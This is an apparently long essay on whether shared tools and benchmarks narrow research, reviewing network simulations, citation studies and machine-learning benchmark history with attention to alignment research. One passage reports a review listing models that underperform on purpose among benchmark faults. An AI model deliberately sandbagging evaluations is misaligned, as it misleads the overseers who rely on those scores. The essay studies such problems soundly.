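In Zollman's simulations, each researcher repeatedly uses the treatment she favours, sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is linked to, and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. He compared a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, a wheel, where one person is also linked to everybody, and a complete network, where everyone sees everyone's results. Over 10,000 runs of each, the ring settled on the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network reached it much faster. Zollman then tried every possible network of up to six people and again found that groups with more links were less reliable.

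Research on stomach ulcers may have gone wrong in a similar way. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer looked at biopsies from over 1,000 patients and saw no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and few tested it for decades. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Robin Warren saw it in 1979 with a different stain, and he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that it causes most ulcers.

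Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's model with a wider range of parameter values. Zollman had set the old treatment's success rate at 0.5 and the new one's at 0.501. With ten researchers each making 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment's rate was 0.51, and vanished at 0.525. The advantage also shrank as the community grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring succeeded in every run but took 1,977 rounds. The ring's advantage grew when researchers made fewer trials per round.

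Limiting communication therefore helps only when few researchers, little data and small differences between the options make learning hard. Rosenstock and colleagues caution that the match between such models and real communities is "loose at best", and that nobody can say with confidence which communities fall in the range where the effect occurs. Alignment research may not be one of them, even though it might seem to fit the description. They also point to remedies that don't require researchers to ignore good data, such as higher standards of evidence or a few stubborn people who keep testing the unpopular option.

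In a version of the model that Zollman published in 2010, strong initial beliefs protected a group against early bad luck even when everyone saw every result. But groups with both strong beliefs and few links often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Communities seem to benefit from transient diversity, meaning variety that lasts long enough for them to test their options properly and then ends. Rosenstock and colleagues say this holds in all the network models they discuss.

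Unlucky results can mislead the researchers in Zollman's model, but with enough trials they would learn which treatment is better. Alignment researchers who all rely on the same misleading proxy could run many more trials without learning which approach is better, and having fewer communication links wouldn't protect them.

### Searching an unknown landscape

Kitcher's and Zollman's examples each have at most two options. In Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), simulated scientists search a landscape where each point is a possible approach to a topic, and the height of that point is how significant the approach's results would be. The scientists don't know the shape of the landscape until they explore it.

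Weisberg and Muldoon modeled three kinds of scientists: those who ignored everyone else, "followers" who preferred approaches that others had already tried, and "mavericks" who avoided those approaches. Groups of followers did worse than scientists working independently, and groups of mavericks did far better than either. In mixed groups, mavericks made the followers more productive, so Weisberg and Muldoon thought a mixture of the two would be ideal in many fields.

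Weisberg and Muldoon's apparent evidence for rewarding originality didn't hold up well. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argued in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. They also said that Weisberg and Muldoon had made errors, and so had not shown any epistemic reason to divide cognitive labour.

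Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, objected that implausible modelling choices made it look best for everyone to be a maverick. In her own version of the landscape, a mixture of explorers and followers does help, with one restriction. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) replicates the original results in another programming language, but finds that small changes to the scientists' rules of behaviour make important differences. So the advice to a funder depends on details of scientists' behaviour that nobody has observed closely enough to choose between the models.

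*Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2017) extended the landscape model to scientists who learn in different ways and found that diversity helps only on sufficiently difficult problems. This agrees with Rosenstock and colleagues' result, though the two models work differently. If alignment is as hard as many of its researchers believe, the agreement gives some support to keeping several approaches going.

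### A 2026 simulation of AI advice

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (August 2026), Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin simulated a community whose members take advice from an AI system. They wanted to test Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's 2024 warning that scientists who rely on the same AI tools may all come to work in the same way while believing they have explored widely.

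Each simulated team of researchers has a strategy made up of 20 yes-or-no decisions. In the paper's running example, teams developing a drug decide things like which machine-learning model to use and which animals to test on. A strategy's score is the average contribution of its 20 decisions, scaled so that the best possible strategy scores 1. Each decision's contribution also depends on K other decisions, with K set at 5 or 9. A change that improves one strategy can therefore worsen another, and a team can get stuck with a strategy that no single change would improve, although much better ones exist.

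A community has 100 teams, which start with random strategies and are linked in a random network. Each team has expertise in 5, 10 or 15 of the decisions and can change only those by itself. In every round, a team does one of three things, and keeps the result only if its score improves:

- With a probability of 0.1 or 0.2, it looks at its most successful neighbour and considers copying the whole strategy.
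- If it isn't copying, it may ask the AI for advice. Fazelpour and colleagues varied the chance of this from 12.5% to 87.5%.
- Otherwise it explores, by reversing one randomly chosen decision within its expertise.

A failed attempt still uses up the round. The AI can advise on only 10 of the 20 decisions, the 10 that Fazelpour and colleagues call computational. They varied how far these 10 could be settled separately from the other 10. On their scale, 1 means the two halves don't affect each other, and 0.6, the lowest value they tried, means 40% of the dependencies cross between them. They ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and compared it with the same community without AI.

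The simplest AI advises every team to copy the ten computational decisions of the best team in the whole community. This advice improved the final average score only when the two halves were largely separate, at 0.8 or above, and mostly when teams asked for it at low to moderate rates. At 0.7 and below, it made little difference at best and did harm when teams used it heavily. It also reduced the variety of strategies in every setting, by 25% on average. Fazelpour and colleagues measured variety as the number of decisions on which two teams differ, averaged over all pairs and added up over the run.

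When the two halves were largely separate, variety fell a great deal but scores rose, because teams were agreeing on something good. Fazelpour and colleagues identify two ways in which the uniform advice did harm. Teams sometimes settled too early on the strategy that looked best at the time. And when the advice didn't suit the rest of a team's strategy, the team rejected it and lost a round it could have spent exploring.

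The effect also depended on the teams' existing expertise. Uniform advice produced large early gains for all teams. Teams with expertise in only 5 decisions kept small gains to the end, but for teams with expertise in 15, the early gains often turned into losses. A community that judged the AI by its first results would have overestimated its long-term benefit.

Fazelpour and colleagues tried two proposed remedies. The first was to have the AI copy from a randomly chosen team in the top tenth instead of always from the best. This preserved the benefits of uniform advice at higher rates of AI use when the two halves were fully separate, but it didn't help when they were closely connected. Choosing at random among good strategies makes the advice more varied, but it doesn't make it better suited to each team's work.

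The other remedy was to personalise the advice. The AI considers a team's whole strategy and recommends reversing the one computational decision that would help that team most. This improved scores across a much wider range of conditions, including those where uniform advice did harm, and at low rates of use it kept variety at least as high as without AI. To check that personalisation was the reason, Fazelpour and colleagues tested an AI that still copied ten decisions from another team, but chose the team whose decisions would work best for the one asking. It also did much better than uniform advice.

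Personalised advice helped least when the two halves were fully separate, probably because it led teams step by step to the nearest good solution and no further, and because teams learned nothing about one half by asking for advice about the other. An AI that could change two decisions at once did better, as did teams that focused their own exploration on the decisions the AI couldn't handle.

These results are probably optimistic about personalised advice. The simulated AI has perfect information about a team's strategy and the effect of every possible change, although a version that sometimes erred did only slightly worse. Teams can also tell immediately whether a suggestion is good, so they lose one round to bad advice. Real researchers may follow bad advice for years, especially when they lack the expertise to judge it. The simulation also doesn't measure how varied real AI agents' ideas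 are, since it specifies in advance how the advice works.

A shared software library resembles the uniform adviser in that everyone who accepts its default settings gets the same ones, whatever the rest of their project looks like. If the comparison holds, defaults should do little harm for choices that researchers can make separately from the rest of a project, such as how to record a model's activations, and more harm for choices that depend on the research question, such as which model to study. But the comparison is loose, because a library doesn't update its defaults every round to match the best project in the field. Fazelpour and colleagues also present their remedies as ways to design AI systems, not as answers to other causes of uniformity.

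### Numbers that nobody has measured

None of these models can be used to work out how many approaches alignment researchers should keep alive, because nobody has measured the numbers they depend on, for alignment or for any other real field. In the illustration with 100 researchers, the number 20 in the formulas for A and B sets how quickly each method responds to extra people. If it were 100, the best policy would be to put everyone on A. The same is true if the number stays at 20 and the field has only 25 researchers. So the model can be used to calculate exactly how many traditions a small field can support, but only if we already know how fast the field's methods respond to effort.

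It is hard to see how anyone could measure the chance that a method succeeds with a given number of people working on it. That would require observing many similar fields working on similar problems with different numbers of researchers. There is only one alignment field, and its researchers can't yet confirm success on the problem they care about most. Publication records can show how many people work on each method and who builds on whose results. These would supply some of the numbers in Kitcher's and Zollman's models, but not the chances of success.

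## Publication records on tools and concentration in other sciences

Scientific papers cite the earlier work they build on, so publication databases are a long record of what researchers paid attention to. Several teams have searched tens of millions of papers for signs that science is concentrating on fewer topics or ideas. Most found some, although critics have traced much of one famous result to missing data. Few studies can show whether tools are responsible. One study designed to isolate the effect of access to a tool found that easier access broadened research.

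### Large fields and their most-cited papers

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014, which the Web of Science database sorts into 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they ranked the 50 most-cited papers and measured how strongly that ranking correlated with the next year's. A correlation of 1 would mean the order stayed the same, and 0 would mean the rankings were unrelated. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a field that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one that published 100,000.

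In electrical engineering, one of their examples, the top 1% of papers collected 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year. At 100,000 papers a year, they collected 16.7%, and the less-cited half's share fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, papers that reached the top 0.1% by citations typically took nine years to get there, as readers found them through other papers' references. In the largest fields, papers got there in less than a year or not at all.

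Chu and Evans think that overloaded readers and reviewers understand a new paper by relating it to well-known work, so authors present their ideas as extensions of famous papers, and ideas that can't be presented that way go unread. They also suggest that when many new ideas arrive at once, attention is split among them and none spreads through the whole field. Neither explanation involves tools, so a field could concentrate just because it grew.

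The main objection is that large fields are usually also old ones. A young field may try many directions, settle on a fruitful one and grow as a result, and a stable list of famous papers would then be a sign of health. Chu and Evans concede in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that their data can't rule this out directly, but they do separate size from age statistically. With calendar year and subject held constant, a tenfold increase in papers goes with a rise of 0.09 in the year-to-year correlation, about as much as 15 years of ageing. A hundredfold increase would then add 0.18, little more than a third of the gap between 0.25 and 0.74, so size seems to matter, but less than that gap suggests.

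The supplement also follows individual electrical engineers over time. When their field was ten times larger, they were about two percentage points more likely to cite a paper from the top 0.1%. This is better evidence than a comparison between fields, because it rules out the explanation that large fields attract people who like famous papers.

Even so, a field's most-cited papers can stay the same without the field stagnating. The most-cited article in molecular biology was published in 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans admit that hardly anyone would call the field stagnant. The article describes a quick way to measure how much protein is in a sample, and biologists presumably cite it because they used the method, whatever question they were working on. A standard tool can therefore top the citation rankings for decades while researchers use it to study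 many different questions, so we couldn't learn much about how narrow interpretability research is by counting the papers that cite TransformerLens, for example.

### The disputed decline in disruptiveness

The most publicised claim about the direction of science concerns whether papers break with earlier work. The Economist recounts that in 2023 Michael Park and his colleagues published an analysis in *Nature* of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, which concluded that both had become much less "disruptive" since the 1950s. Their measure, the CD index, depends on what later papers cite. Let F be the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. Then:

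CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The index runs from −1 to 1. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62 based on citations from its first five years, because people who cited it mostly did not also cite the earlier models it replaced.

In an invented example, ten later papers cite a paper but none of its references (F), ten cite both the paper and its references (B), and 30 cite only the references (R). The paper's score is an unremarkable 0. If the database loses the paper's reference list, B and R fall to zero and all 20 papers that cite it count towards F. The score becomes 20/20, the highest possible.

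Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, showed that papers recorded as having no references were common. A bug in plotting software had left 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 out of the original charts, although Park and his colleagues had included them in the averages. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 such papers that were recorded as having no references and found that 93 did have them. Such entries are more frequent among older papers, and without them the decline in papers' disruptiveness almost vanished. Holst and colleagues concluded that the decline mostly reflected improvements in record-keeping.

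Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics had used a free database with about three times as many papers without references as the original study's database. Of the 100 papers the critics looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. Park and colleagues then ran the critics' statistical model on the original data and still found a significant decline in disruptiveness of 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, which they describe as roughly the difference between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

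Both sides repeated their cases in *Nature* in August 2026. The Brussels university VUB (2026), where Holst works, says that correcting the errors removes almost the entire decline, though the title of the published critique says only that artefacts "can partially drive" it. Park's business school, INSEAD, says that the decline is still large. A real but modest decline would fit what both teams found. In the 2023 study, the average score in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to 0 in 2010, so a fall of 0.082 is less than a quarter of the original one. The comparison is rough because the smaller figure also adjusts for changes in how authors cite.

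Other critics doubt the measure itself. According to *The Economist*, Alexander Petersen and his colleagues argue that average scores would fall anyway as the number of papers available to cite grows, and that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) object to a recent paper in *Science* that used the index to link declining disruption to the lack of mandatory retirement for academics.

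Even an undisputed decline in disruptiveness would be weak evidence of narrowing, because a field could study more topics than ever while every paper extended earlier work. More relevant here, the same 2023 study found that papers cited a less diverse set of earlier work over time, and that a growing share of citations went to the top 1% of papers. The study used this to explain the fall in disruptiveness and did not attribute it to tools.

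### AI tools and the range of topics

The largest study of tools and the range of research is Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They collected 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, and trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75%. Most used methods such as support vector machines and image-recognition networks, since chatbots arrived only at the end of the period.

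To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues had a second model convert each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Citations were also spread more unequally among AI papers, and the papers that cited a given AI paper cited one another 22% less often. Hao and colleagues interpret this pattern as many researchers working around one popular result while paying little attention to each other's work.

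Their results also suggest a reason. The popularity of a topic, its earlier impact and its funding were almost unrelated to where scientists used AI. The amount of available data did matter, so AI work collected in areas that already had plenty of it. Individual scientists also had good reason to use AI. Those who did published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. In Kitcher's terms, credit drew researchers toward one method, and there was no reward for keeping the others going.

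Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics, but their comparison doesn't quite show this. They compared papers that used AI with papers in the same sciences that did not. A geologist might give up a poorly documented question for one with a large dataset, which would narrow her field, or she might keep the old question and write the AI paper as well, which would not. Either way, the AI papers would cluster more tightly than the rest. Since people who use AI publish much more, some of their AI papers may well be additional ones. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully identify cause and effect, and that a narrower focus may help scientists replicate results and find practical solutions to specific problems.

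However, they also found that the papers citing an AI paper are spread 3.46% more widely, on average, than those citing other papers. Using AI to get a result apparently doesn't narrow the work that builds on it. The narrowing seems to come from scientists' initial choice of questions, which is also what critics of standard tools in alignment worry about.

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, found a more favourable result in a study of over a million papers. They called a paper creative if it was both novel and highly cited. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the most creative tenth. Papers that used an existing AI model as a tool did best at combining earlier knowledge in unusual ways, while papers whose authors had modified a model for their own problem introduced more new terms. This study is also correlational,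 and because AI papers are cited more, as Hao and colleagues found, popularity may explain part of their advantage.

The two studies can both be right. A hundred papers may each combine ideas in a surprising way and still all be about proteins with known structures. Ding and colleagues could not have detected this because they scored papers one at a time, whereas Hao and colleagues measured batches. A critic worried about what a whole field neglects needs to measure batches. But the difference between using a tool as supplied and modifying it may matter for alignment, where many newcomers start with trained sparse autoencoders they did not build.

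### Probes, genes and engineered mice

Biologists noticed long before the current AI tools that their attention was uneven. In *Too many roads not taken* (2011), Aled Edwards and his colleagues pointed out that most research on human proteins still concerned those known before the human genome was sequenced. Research followed the availability of good chemical probes, small molecules that each act on one particular protein and let researchers see what it does. Proteins without a probe got little attention, including some that genetic studies had linked to disease.

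Chemists may, however, make probes mainly for proteins that people already find interesting. Thomas Stoeger and his colleagues partly addressed this objection in 2018, in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*. They could predict fairly accurately how many papers each human gene had received from a small set of its chemical, physical and biological properties, together with what was known about similar genes in laboratory animals. A gene's popularity can't have caused its properties. Many of these properties affect how easy a gene is to study with standard methods, which suggests that ease of study influences which genes scientists choose. But the same properties could also be connected with a gene's importance, and a prediction doesn't show what would happen if the methods changed.

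To find that out, one needs a change in the tools that didn't result from researchers' own interests, and a comparable group that the change didn't affect. *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), by Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and their colleagues, uses such a natural experiment. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements that relaxed patent restrictions on academic use of certain genetically engineered mice. The agreements did not cover other engineered mice. Each mouse had been described in a particular paper, so the researchers could track the work that cited that paper before and after the agreements.

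They used a method called difference-in-differences. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the papers on the newly freed mice drew ten follow-on studies a year before the agreements and 18 afterwards, while those on the other mice went from ten to 13. Something other than the agreements, such as the growth of biology, presumably added three studies to both groups, so the estimated effect of easier access is the remaining five. The same subtraction works for the number of new topics. The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agreements, which would be false if, for instance, the institutes had negotiated over mice that were about to become fashionable anyway.

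Follow-on research on the freed mice increased, and Murray and her colleagues report that researchers taking more diverse paths accounted for much of the increase. This is the best evidence here on whether a shared tool narrows research, and it contradicts the simplest version of the critics' argument. It doesn't refute the whole argument, because both groups of mice already existed and only the terms of access changed. The study compares a standard tool that is easy to get with one that is hard to get, so it doesn't show what biologists would have worked on if nobody had engineered mice at all.

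Still, much of what TransformerLens provided was easier access, since companies already had similar software for their own staff. If interpretability works like mouse genetics, making the tool public should have brought in people with different questions. One reason to doubt the comparison is that biologists can use an engineered mouse to study cancer, ageing or behaviour, while a sparse autoencoder gives one kind of answer, a list of features. TransformerLens is closer to the mouse, since people can use it to record or change activations for many purposes.

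Interpretability researchers could look for a similar natural experiment. Google supplies trained sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models, so researchers could compare how work on Gemma 3 and work on a similar open model without them changed after the autoencoders were released. If the number of papers on Gemma 3 grew faster and most of them used sparse autoencoders, that would suggest that the tools had influenced which models and methods people chose. To show narrowing, researchers would also have to find out what those people had stopped doing. The evidence would be weaker than in the mouse comparison because Google chose when to release the tools and for which model.

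### Counts of alignment research

The closest equivalent to these studies for alignment is *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022). It collected papers and posts from many sources but focused on 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish short pieces, and 707 papers from a preprint server. Their combined output rose from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022.

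Kirchner and colleagues converted titles and abstracts into points, much as Hao and colleagues did later, and used an algorithm to sort them into five clusters. Before naming each cluster, they looked at who had written the most in it.

| Cluster | What it covers | Articles | Share | Bylines of its five most frequent authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | 988 | 31% | 444 |
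| Value alignment | Working out human preferences and keeping AI from acting against them | 670 | 21% | 165 |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 19% | 75 |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | 18% | 163 |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | 12% | 70 |

Foundations was the oldest line of work, and the others developed beside it, so the field was broadening up to 2022. Kirchner and colleagues thought its exploratory state might be a strength, because it helps keep a field from becoming rigid. The last column of the table is a reason for caution, though, because the five most frequent authors in foundations have 444 bylines on 988 articles, while the top five in tool alignment have 75 on 593. A topic that depends so heavily on a few people can shrink because two of them change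 their minds or their jobs, even if tools play no part.

The map also has the missing-data problem, on a smaller scale. The number of preprints appeared to fall sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept rising. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their collection had missed recent papers, so they trained a program to recognise alignment research and ran it on the preprint server's AI section. With the papers it found included, preprints rose as fast as forum posts. Anyone who repeats the exercise will face the same difficulty, and the databases behind the large studies won't solve it. Web of Science largely leaves out forum posts, which made up about three quarters of the articles that Kirchner and colleagues first collected from the forum and the preprint server.

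The method has two other limits. The number of clusters was partly a judgement, and a different number would make the field look more or less varied. Kirchner and colleagues also warn that articles in the same cluster may use quite different methods. If every researcher in all five clusters had begun to use the same technique, which is the kind of narrowing that critics of shared tools mostly fear, the count of topics would have stayed the same.

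The map ends just before TransformerLens and sparse autoencoders became popular. For later years, the usual reference is the *Shallow review of technical AI safety*, a list of research agendas that volunteers first compiled in 2023 and have updated since. It sorts work by agenda, which is closer to method than Kirchner's topics are, and roughly estimates how many people work on each one. Those estimates are useful for spotting neglected agendas, but they are hard to compare over time because the editors decide what counts as a separate agenda, and a longer list may only mean that they have split an old entry. The estimates also can't be compared directly with the 2022 counts, which are of articles rather than people, so the two sources together can't show whether alignment research has narrowed.

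## What benchmarks did to machine learning, and whether safety research repeats it

Most alignment researchers take their methods from machine learning, so its history is the nearest precedent for what standard tests might do to alignment research. Machine learning has records that alignment lacks. Its researchers have compared methods by scoring them on the same data for decades, and a public catalogue shows which papers used which datasets each year. They can also collect new data to check whether an old score was misleading.

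### How a shared score organizes a field

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a machine-learning benchmark has a stated problem, a dataset split into training and test parts, a scoring rule, and a public ranking. In the MNIST benchmark, for instance, a program learns from labelled pictures and is then scored on the share of new pictures it labels correctly.

The American defence research agency DARPA started benchmarking to find out what it was getting for its money, as Koch and Peterson (2024) recount in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. It had largely stopped funding speech recognition because researchers had promised far more than they delivered. In 1985 one of its managers, Allen Sears, proposed a contest. The program that transcribed the most words correctly from new recordings would win the grant, and all the contestants would have to share their methods.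 At the first contest, in 1987, a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University competed against a statistical model from the company BBN. Linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly that year and clearly the next, against more teams.

According to Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), benchmarking then spread beyond DARPA with the help of David Aha, a graduate student who put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. Koch and Peterson think benchmarks let researchers work productively without agreeing on what intelligence is, because any method with a good score deserved attention. Decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks were each popular at different times in the 1990s and 2000s. Benchmarking coexisted with a variety of methods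 for about 25 years, so a shared score doesn't narrow a field by itself.

### How a score can mislead

Researchers overfit to a test when they adjust a method to suit the test examples, so that the score goes up but the method gets no better. This can happen without anyone training a program on the test. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers. About half will score slightly above 50% by luck. He reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question across all 1,000 sets. The majority answers will score about 60%, although he hasn't read the questions. On 10,000 new questions they would score about 50%. A research community could overfit in the same way by accident if its members keep copying whatever scored well last time.

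A score can also diverge from the quality people take it to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half relied on a contested definition of what they were supposed to measure, or on no definition. For a little under half, the designers gave neither evidence nor a reasoned case that the benchmark measured it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of benchmark faults from 2014 to 2024 and sorts the complaints into nine groups, including poor records of how people gathered the test data and models that can underperform on purpose. The review selected papers mainly about what is wrong with benchmarks, so it can't show how many benchmarks are sound.

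Finally, a fixed score leaves out a method's other strengths. Machine learning papers used to include learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and show which methods learn from little data. According to Koch and Peterson, tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced them. A method that needs a tenth of the data but scores a point lower is now harder to get noticed. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) warn of path dependence, in which a benchmark and a type of model reinforce each other until the field has difficulty changing direction.

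### What the critics counted

The best evidence that machine-learning research did concentrate comes from Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*. They used Papers With Code, a catalogue that links papers to the datasets they use, to study 133 research tasks such as face recognition and sentiment analysis. For each task and year they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if papers use all of a task's datasets equally often, and 1 if they all use the same one.

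After controlling for the size and age of the task, the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In language research, the rise was smaller and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. The median in 2020 was 0.60. A task with five datasets would have that coefficient if one accounted for 68 of every 100 uses and the others for eight each. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

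Papers concentrated on a few datasets even though alternatives were available. Across tasks, a median of 62.5% of the datasets in use were made specifically for the task, but papers used datasets borrowed from other tasks a median of 57.8% of the time. Only 7.49% of image generation papers tested their programs on data collected for that purpose. A new benchmark is therefore not enough to draw researchers away from an old one, and building more tools may not be enough to broaden alignment research.

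Other counts also show researchers relying on the same few datasets. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that the most popular 5% of computer vision datasets were used in as many papers as the other 95%. Fairness research, which looks for prejudice in automated decisions, is closer to AI safety than computer vision is. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) finds that eight of that field's ten most popular datasets were still among the top ten in 2023. The main newcomer, Folktables, appeared in ten papers, while the popular older dataset it might have replaced still appeared in 13.

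These studies show narrowing in the sense used here, since Koch and colleagues measured dataset use at several dates. That doesn't show that ideas narrowed too, because a hundred papers can test a hundred different ideas on one set of pictures, just as biologists with different questions use the same protein assay. Koch and colleagues also accept that some concentration is "necessary and healthy", because a community can only find out whether a benchmark is good by using it a lot.

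Koch and Peterson looked at machine learning methods. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below that of any rival. From 2013, publications on neural networks multiplied while the number on other methods stayed about the same. Other methods therefore made up a shrinking share of the field, a result Koch and Peterson call an "epistemic monoculture".

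Koch and Peterson give several causes for the field's convergence, including benchmarking. If a paper's worth depends on beating the record, the safest plan is to make a small change to the method that holds it. But neural networks also gained more than other methods from graphics chips and huge datasets, and the large technology companies that could pay for both had little reason to explore anything else. Koch and Peterson don't separate these influences, but benchmarks had been in use for a quarter of a century before the field converged, which suggests that they weren't enough on their own.

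Whether the narrowing was premature depends on what a researcher wanted. A ten-point lead was a very good reason to commit to neural networks for anyone who wanted accuracy, but no reason for anyone who wanted to know how a program reached its answers. A person can read a small decision tree from top to bottom, but nobody can do that with a large neural network. Neural networks had this weakness from the start, but the score didn't measure it, and interpretability researchers now work on it.

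### The case for benchmarks

Koch and Peterson say that the field made its most dramatic progress after it gave up setting its own goals, and largely because it did so, so they do not regard the episode as a simple mistake. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), defends benchmarks more warmly. He thinks that without ImageNet the community might have taken many more years to accept neural networks, or might never have accepted them. Neural networks carried a stigma that only a striking result on a test everyone understood could remove. The statistical speech model of 1987 had won over its critics in the same way. Standard scores can help an unpopular approach gain acceptance, provided its merit shows up in the score.

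In "Data Science at the Singularity" (2024), the statistician David Donoho argues more generally that some fields now move very fast because their members share data, share code that others can run at once, and compete on tasks with an agreed score. Each researcher can reproduce a rival's result in minutes, change one thing and see whether the score improves. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility" and thinks it explains much of what people attribute to the special power of AI. Alignment researchers can share data and code, and largely do, with open models and libraries such as TransformerLens, but they would also need a score worth competing on.

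Competition on a fixed test ought to produce overfitting. To check whether it had, Recht and colleagues followed the original instructions for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, another popular image collection, to build new test sets, then ran existing models on both the old and the new pictures (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the models stayed in much the same order, and a model that was one point better than another on the old ImageNet test was about 1.1 points better on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to accidents of the old test, the newest models would have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that a decade of reuse had done little damage.

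In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt grants most of the critics' points, including that benchmarks give large companies a structural advantage, and then asks what the scientific case for benchmarks could be. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary from his institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes benchmarks as the only restraint in a field where researchers otherwise do as they please.

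Part of his answer comes from earlier work with Avrim Blum on contests. The man with the random answers succeeded because he learned the exact score of every set he submitted. If the organizers announce a score only when it beats the record by a clear margin, he learns almost nothing from his failures, and the error in the ranking grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. Researchers loosely follow the same rule when they ignore everything except new records. Hardt and Olawale Salaudeen later built ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but very different in other respects, and trained the best-known image models on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

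Even so, benchmarks go wrong, and a field needs to be able to give them up. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024 after paying programmers to weed out bad ones. It became the score that AI companies quoted for coding. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Its staff had rechecked 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. In September the research group Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed". *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, treats such corrections as the sign of a maturing field.

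The company took about a year and a half to retire the test, which its makers had checked by hand, and it easily found harder ones. It could retire the test because programmers can read a solution and tell whether it works. Branford and Kraft are less hopeful about the culture around benchmarks. They point out that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and that neither OpenAI nor the organization that made it disclosed this until OpenAI had announced a model's record score on it. They argue that prestige and influence increasingly go to the few laboratories that can afford to compete, and that this narrows the research others can pursue. Their paper is a philosophical argument about justice, and they don't measure the narrowing.

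### Whether safety scores measure safety

AI safety benchmarks came late, and many appeared at once. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey in which about 46% of the safety benchmarks dated from 2023. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, a team led from the Center for AI Safety, asked whether such benchmarks measured anything new. They suspected that scores on many of them rose whenever a model became more capable in general, which would let a company present a bigger model as a safer one.

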